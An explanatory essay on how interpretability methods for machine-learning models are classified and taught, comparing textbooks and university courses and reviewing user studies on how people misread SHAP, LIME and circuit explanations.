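| **Not a transformer** | Random forest: columns supply the features; no heads to study | Mamba: the analyst must choose features; a recurrent state but no heads |
| **Transformer** | TabPFN: columns supply the features; heads to study | GPT-2: the analyst must choose features; heads to study |

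Shapley values are hard to define for GPT-2 and Mamba because their input is text. TabPFN has attention heads because it is a transformer, even though its input is a table. Probes and patching work for all three networks, but not for a random forest, which has no learned activations to read or overwrite.

Neither the type of data nor the architecture determines how a model reaches its decision. TabPFN and TabICL both use attention to read tables, but they make their final decisions differently. Textbooks' reliance on tabular examples therefore explains why students may struggle to apply SHAP to a prompt, but not why SHAP doesn't reveal a model's internal steps, since it doesn't reveal them for tables either.

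### Access as an alternative to the label

Someone choosing a method could ask what access it needs instead of whether it is model-agnostic. The levels below are ordered roughly from least to most access.

| What the user can obtain | What becomes possible | Textbook label |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Shapley values from similarity scores | Model-agnostic |
| Probabilities of outputs | LIME, TracLLM, Shapley values for a given answer | Model-agnostic |
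| Gradients | Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients | Model-specific |
| Activations to read | Probes, SAEs | Model-specific |
| Activations to overwrite | Patching, ablation, steering | Model-specific |
| Weights | Analysis of connections that hold for every prompt | Model-specific |

The textbook label divides this list into only two groups, but finer differences in access often matter in practice. TracLLM and llmSHAP are both model-agnostic, but TracLLM needs the probability of a given answer, so a user who receives only text can run llmSHAP but not TracLLM. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the model's probabilities to score tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) presents a method for users of commercial models, whose interfaces don't provide gradients or attention weights.

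The level of access also explains the results on Mamba better than the label does. Probes and patching require only activations that can be read or overwritten, and a recurrent model like Mamba has those too.

But access isn't sufficient, because a method may also assume parts that the model lacks, such as heads or a residual stream. Mamba, for example, has no attention map, so even someone with all its weights can't read one. Molnar's definition combines the question of access with the question of which parts a method assumes. Asking them separately is a better guide than the label to whether a method will run.

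Full access to a model doesn't guarantee that a method's results will be accurate. Huang and Chan had full access to both of their language models, but some of the methods they ran did worse than random scores.

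## Textbooks, courses and studies of people who read explanations

Even an accurate explanation can mislead someone who misunderstands what it measures. Many people learn to read explanations from textbooks and university courses, which vary widely in how much they cover the internals of language models.

### Two textbooks

Molnar's book mostly teaches model-agnostic methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Its table of contents on Leanpub lists 15 chapters on these methods and five on neural networks. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar introduces each of those five with a question: what features the network learned, how each pixel contributed to a prediction, which concepts the network learned, how someone could fool it, and how much a training example influenced a prediction. None of these questions is about how a network gets from its learned features to an output, which is what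 a circuit explains.

This omission fits the book's stated focus on post-hoc, model-agnostic methods. In the third edition, Molnar still used mainly tabular data for the examples, replacing a cancer dataset with a more accessible one about penguins. A student who moves on to the paper about GPT-2 Small's circuit for "Anna" can classify its method as post-hoc and model-specific, but may have had little practice with the kind of question it addresses.

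Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, start from language models instead. The August 2026 release of their free draft textbook includes a chapter on interpretability that they describe as about half written. In the introduction, they say that interpretability works by uncovering "the model's internal linguistic structures or computation". They don't use the three distinctions there, and their examples are sentences. In "plug a few diversified mutual funds", one attention head at "funds" attends to the verb "plug". In another sentence, a head at "her" attends to "she", the earlier mention of the same woman.

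A student who starts with these examples is unlikely to think of an explanation as a ranking of columns, but could mistake structure for computation, because the definition covers both and the examples show only structure. A head that attends from an object to its verb follows the grammar of the sentence, but researchers would have to ablate or patch the head to find out whether the model uses this information.

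### Courses that start with the taxonomy

Several current courses still teach the classical scheme first. The learning outcomes of the University of Tartu's *Masinõppe erikursus* (2026), a special course in machine learning, include contrasting intrinsic with post-hoc interpretability and global with local interpretability. Its seminars cover intrinsically interpretable models, then local model-agnostic methods, then global explanations. Paderborn University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, taught in summer 2026, follows almost the same order as Molnar's table of contents, from interpretable models through global and local model-agnostic methods to model-specific techniques for neural networks.

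The 2026–27 syllabus for the University of Cambridge's *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* begins with a taxonomy, then covers five other topics before introducing mechanistic interpretability. The reading list for the previous year's course, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tags two papers on counterfactual explanations as "post-hoc" and the paper on the indirect-object circuit as "MechInt" and "LLMs". Both kinds of work are post-hoc by Molnar's definition. The tags may be only a convenience, but a student could infer from them that a circuit is an alternative to a post-hoc explanation. ROME, the fact-editing technique, also has the "MechInt" tag, although Nanda's guide to the field excluded it.

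The labels in Politecnico di Torino's 2025–26 course conflict more directly with Molnar's. One set of slides has the heading "Post-hoc (model agnostic) – local – gradient-based explanation methods", but these methods are model-specific by Molnar's definition. Perhaps the instructors mean that gradients are available for any neural network, but a student who has read Molnar would need to be told that.

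The course covers mechanistic work in a separate lecture near the end. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ciravegna, 2026) begins with image classifiers and introduces features, circuits and universality, the idea that different networks develop similar features and circuits. The part on language models covers simplified transformers, the logit lens and sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The outline uses "circuits" as a heading for image networks but not for language models.

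Peters, in *Interpretability*, a lecture for a 2025 course on natural language processing, uses a simpler division, with one part on interpretable models such as decision trees, one on attribution and one on mechanistic interpretability, which includes SAEs and induction heads. Integrated Gradients and LIME appear together under attribution, even though only LIME is model-agnostic. This grouping shows students that both methods score the input. The three parts closely resemble the three threads of research that Sharkey and colleagues describe.

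### Courses that start with questions

Northeastern University (2026) organises a course on how language models work internally by method, and gives a question for many of the weekly topics. The question for probes is "Is the information there?" and the one for attribution is "Which input tokens matter?" Circuits come a week after attribution and are described as "reverse-engineering end-to-end algorithms". Students read the indirect-object paper that week, so they learn about attribution and circuits as answers to different questions.

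Stanford first offered an interpretability course, CS 221M, in spring 2026 and received more than 200 applications. One lecture covers behavioural analysis and input attribution. Most of the others cover probes, steering and causal methods, and one is entirely about designing counterfactuals. That lecture is useful preparation for reading circuit papers, because their results depend on the choice of counterfactual prompt.

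| Book or course | Organised by | Examples | Where circuits appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molnar | The three distinctions | Mostly tables, with some text and images | No chapter of their own |
| Jurafsky and Martin | Language models and their applications | Sentences | Not in the introduction's account of interpretability |
| Politecnico di Torino | Stages of model building, then the three distinctions | Image classifiers and language models in the mechanistic lecture | One topic in a late lecture |
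| Northeastern University | Method | Prompts for language models | A week of their own |
| Stanford | Method, with an emphasis on causal tests | Mainly language models | In no lecture title, though the course teaches the methods used to test them |

Starting with questions doesn't remove every ambiguity. The lecture slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) pair "How did the model make that prediction?" with input attributions. Taken alone, "how" suggests a mechanism, but an attribution only shows which words mattered. The slides reserve circuits for a separate question, whether a model uses a human-like mechanism to solve a task.

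Some instructors teach the gap between evidence and explanation directly. *Foundations*, the first week's material in a Northeastern University course, applies the logit lens to a model completing "Miles Davis plays the". The top candidate changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" to "trumpet". Students then consider a result from Wendler and colleagues, who found that the middle layers often decode to English when a model translates from French to Chinese. The model may use English as an intermediate language, or the last step may just favour English tokens because of its training data. Students have to design an experiment to distinguish these explanations. The three textbook labels would not lead students to this experiment, since both explanations concern the same post-hoc method applied to the same layers.

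Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, makes a similar point about tests that use only inputs and outputs. In Mueller's example, a sentiment classifier labels "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative, so it seems to work. Mueller then shows its code, a list of rules that looks for words such as "great" and "hate" and labels the sentence positive if it finds none. These rules would label "Nothing here is worth watching" as positive. The two test sentences could not have exposed this fault, but a wider set could.

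Other teachers explicitly aim to teach such judgements. In *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) expects students to distinguish between evidence from probes and causal evidence from patching, and to decide when behavioural tests are enough. UC Berkeley's graduate reading group *AI Interpretability* (2026) spends four weeks on what interpretability is for and which questions it can answer before turning to methods.

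Conference tutorials give learners conflicting impressions of how new mechanistic interpretability is. *Beyond Input Attribution* (Pastor, Poeta and colleagues, 2025) presents it as going beyond SHAP and LIME. *Explain AI Models*, a NeurIPS tutorial from the same year, teaches that work on inputs, training data and components shares basic techniques and differs mainly in perspective. Both descriptions are defensible, because researchers can use the same techniques to compute explanations of different things.

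### Can people predict a model from its explanations?

A syllabus shows what teachers cover, but researchers have to test people to learn what readers understand. Two experiments from 2020 did this for the classical methods.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. This is a weaker standard than Lipton's, which requires that a person can step through the model's calculations.

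The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They randomly assigned each student a dataset and an explanation method, and ten students returned for a second combination. After exclusions, the researchers had 2,166 responses from 39 tests. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were neural networks, but neither was a transformer.

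The participants took two kinds of test.

- **Forward simulation:** participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the new inputs again.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

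In both tests, the gain in accuracy between the two rounds measures how much the explanations helped. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, so participants couldn't do well by simply giving the correct answer.

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly 70.7% of the time on the tabular data and 62.7% on the reviews. The table below shows how many percentage points each method added to this accuracy, with the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval. Anchor finds rules that nearly guarantee a prediction. The prototype method shows a similar training example, the decision-boundary method shows edits that flip the prediction, and the composite combines all four methods.

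| Method | Tabular data | Text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchor | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

LIME on tabular data was the only combination with a clear gain. LIME's gain was 10.3 points larger on tabular data than on text, but a rough calculation that treats the groups as independent gives a margin of error of 13 points for that difference. The experiment therefore shows that success on tabular data doesn't guarantee success on text, but it doesn't establish that the type of data caused the difference.

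In one example of how explanations can fail, the model gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet". Its prediction switched to negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for the positive rating, which left open what would happen without the word. LIME had given all its chosen words tiny weights, so participants could not have guessed from them that changing a few words would matter. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods need to distinguish sufficient from necessary factors.

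Participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations were helping them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the model's prediction. On text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.8, but raised participants' accuracy by only one point. Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations helped participants predict the model's output more accurately. The same problem may affect mechanistic research, where people often judge whether a learned feature's name seems apt. The annotators who rated Steerling-8B's concept names, for instance, were not asked to predict the model's behaviour from them.

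In the composite condition, participants received several explanations of one prediction. They liked the combination, but it produced no clear gain in either kind of data. The experiment wasn't designed to isolate cases where the explanations conflicted, so it can't show how people resolve such conflicts.

### How data scientists read the plots

Hase and Bansal tested students, while Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build models for a living or work closely with them. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met, such as missing values and duplicate categories. Then they planted several of these problems in a table of census records and watched 11 participants look for them.

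Six participants used a generalized additive model, which is interpretable by design because it adds up a separate effect for each column. The other five used SHAP to explain an ensemble of boosted trees. Everyone received a tutorial, and both tools provided local and global plots.

For one of the planted problems, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average, which produced a spike in the plots. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One of the others wrote that age 38 had the most positive influence and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated how confident they were that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

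Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data and tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the column names so that the least important columns appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion and rated the model just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness low, and 14.2% were neutral.

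The survey also included a question about what the axes of the plots represented. One axis always showed a score, such as a SHAP value. The table gives the percentage of descriptions in each category.

| Description of the score axis | Local plots | Plots of one column's effect | Global plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Partly accurate | 16.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Superficial, such as repeating the axis title | 23.4 | 43.0 | 48.2 |
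| Wrong | 54.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

People who gave wrong descriptions often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. People can therefore read a value off a plot without knowing what it means.

Participants who used the additive model read the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP, felt more confident and found the work less demanding. This is some evidence that the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods matters to readers. But the two tools drew different plots of different models, so the advantage may come from the design of the plots. Using an intrinsically interpretable model also did not prevent careless reading, since the participant who accepted the spike at 38 was using one.

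More transparency isn't always better for readers either. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the outputs of models with few features. But too much visible detail led some people to follow a model when it was wrong, which the experimenters attributed to information overload. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes could plausibly have the same effect, though the experiment didn't include one.

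Some students now learn about these problems. *Interpretable and Explainable AI*, a course taught in spring 2026, assigns the study by Kaur and colleagues in its second week.

### Which misreadings are likely?

Neither experiment compared readers who had learned the three distinctions with readers who hadn't, and no participant saw a circuit. The experiments therefore can't show whether learning the distinctions helps or harms a reader of mechanistic claims. But they show that educated readers misinterpret explanations of tabular models, for which the distinctions work well. So a student who misreads a circuit might have misread it even without learning the taxonomy.

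A direct test would be easy to design. Instructors could teach half of a class the three distinctions and the other half which question each method answers. Both groups would then study the 26-head circuit for "Anna" and predict what happens when a researcher disables certain heads or changes the sentence. Northeastern University invites students to join a study of what they learn from its course, and that study could provide some evidence if it includes such questions. For now, the evidence for particular misreadings comes from the wording of teaching materials and from how people read older tools.

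#### A circuit taken for a feature ranking

Students who know permutation importance or SHAP may read a circuit as a list of the most important parts. In GPT-2 Small, the name-mover heads would be near the top of such a list, so these students would expect the model to fail without them. But the backup heads largely make up for their loss. Students who understood the circuit as a set of interacting steps would be less surprised.

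The teaching materials make it plausible that readers would mistake a circuit diagram for a ranking. The tutorial at NeurIPS presents scores for components alongside scores for inputs, and benchmarks do rank the connections in a model. The survey by Kaur and colleagues offers some support, because its global plots ranked columns by importance and hardly anyone could say what the scores meant. People who misunderstand an ordinary ranking are unlikely to notice when a diagram isn't one. Some papers on circuits report little more than a ranking, though, so reading a circuit this way isn't always a mistake.

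#### "Global" taken for "complete"

Molnar's earlier definition of "global" refers to the entire model's behaviour, so a reader who remembers only that definition could expect too much of an average. If a feature adds 10 to half of a model's predictions and subtracts 10 from the other half, its average effect is zero, although it changes every prediction. The same reader could also misjudge a circuit for a single task if a survey labels it global, as Palikhe and colleagues' survey does.

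The evidence from studies of people is mixed. Some participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which neither tool could do. This shows that people overestimate explanations, but not that the word "global" causes them to. *Gamut* (2019) found that professional data scientists often weigh simplicity against completeness when they interpret models, so at least some practitioners know that an explanation can leave things out.

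#### "Post-hoc" taken for "rationalization"

In everyday English, a post-hoc explanation is often an excuse somebody invents afterwards. Some of the technical literature encourages a similar reading. Hase and Bansal summarise an influential argument by Cynthia Rudin, who contrasts models whose computations people can understand directly with post-hoc explanations, which may be misleading approximations. Activation patching is also applied after training, but it runs the model itself, so a student who concluded from this contrast that every post-hoc method produces just a plausible story would be mistaken.

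The opposite mistake is to assume that circuits can't be post-hoc because they describe real steps. The tags in the Cambridge reading list could suggest this, and so could the project areas in *Interpretable and Explainable AI*, which list post-hoc explanations and mechanistic interpretability separately. Both mistakes treat "post-hoc" as a judgment about whether an explanation is faithful, when the term only describes when the explanation is produced.

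Studies of people offer little evidence that the label "post-hoc" makes readers too suspicious. In research by Kaur and colleagues, participants trusted SHAP, a post-hoc tool, too readily, and some gave its popularity as a reason. However, they may not have thought of it as post-hoc.
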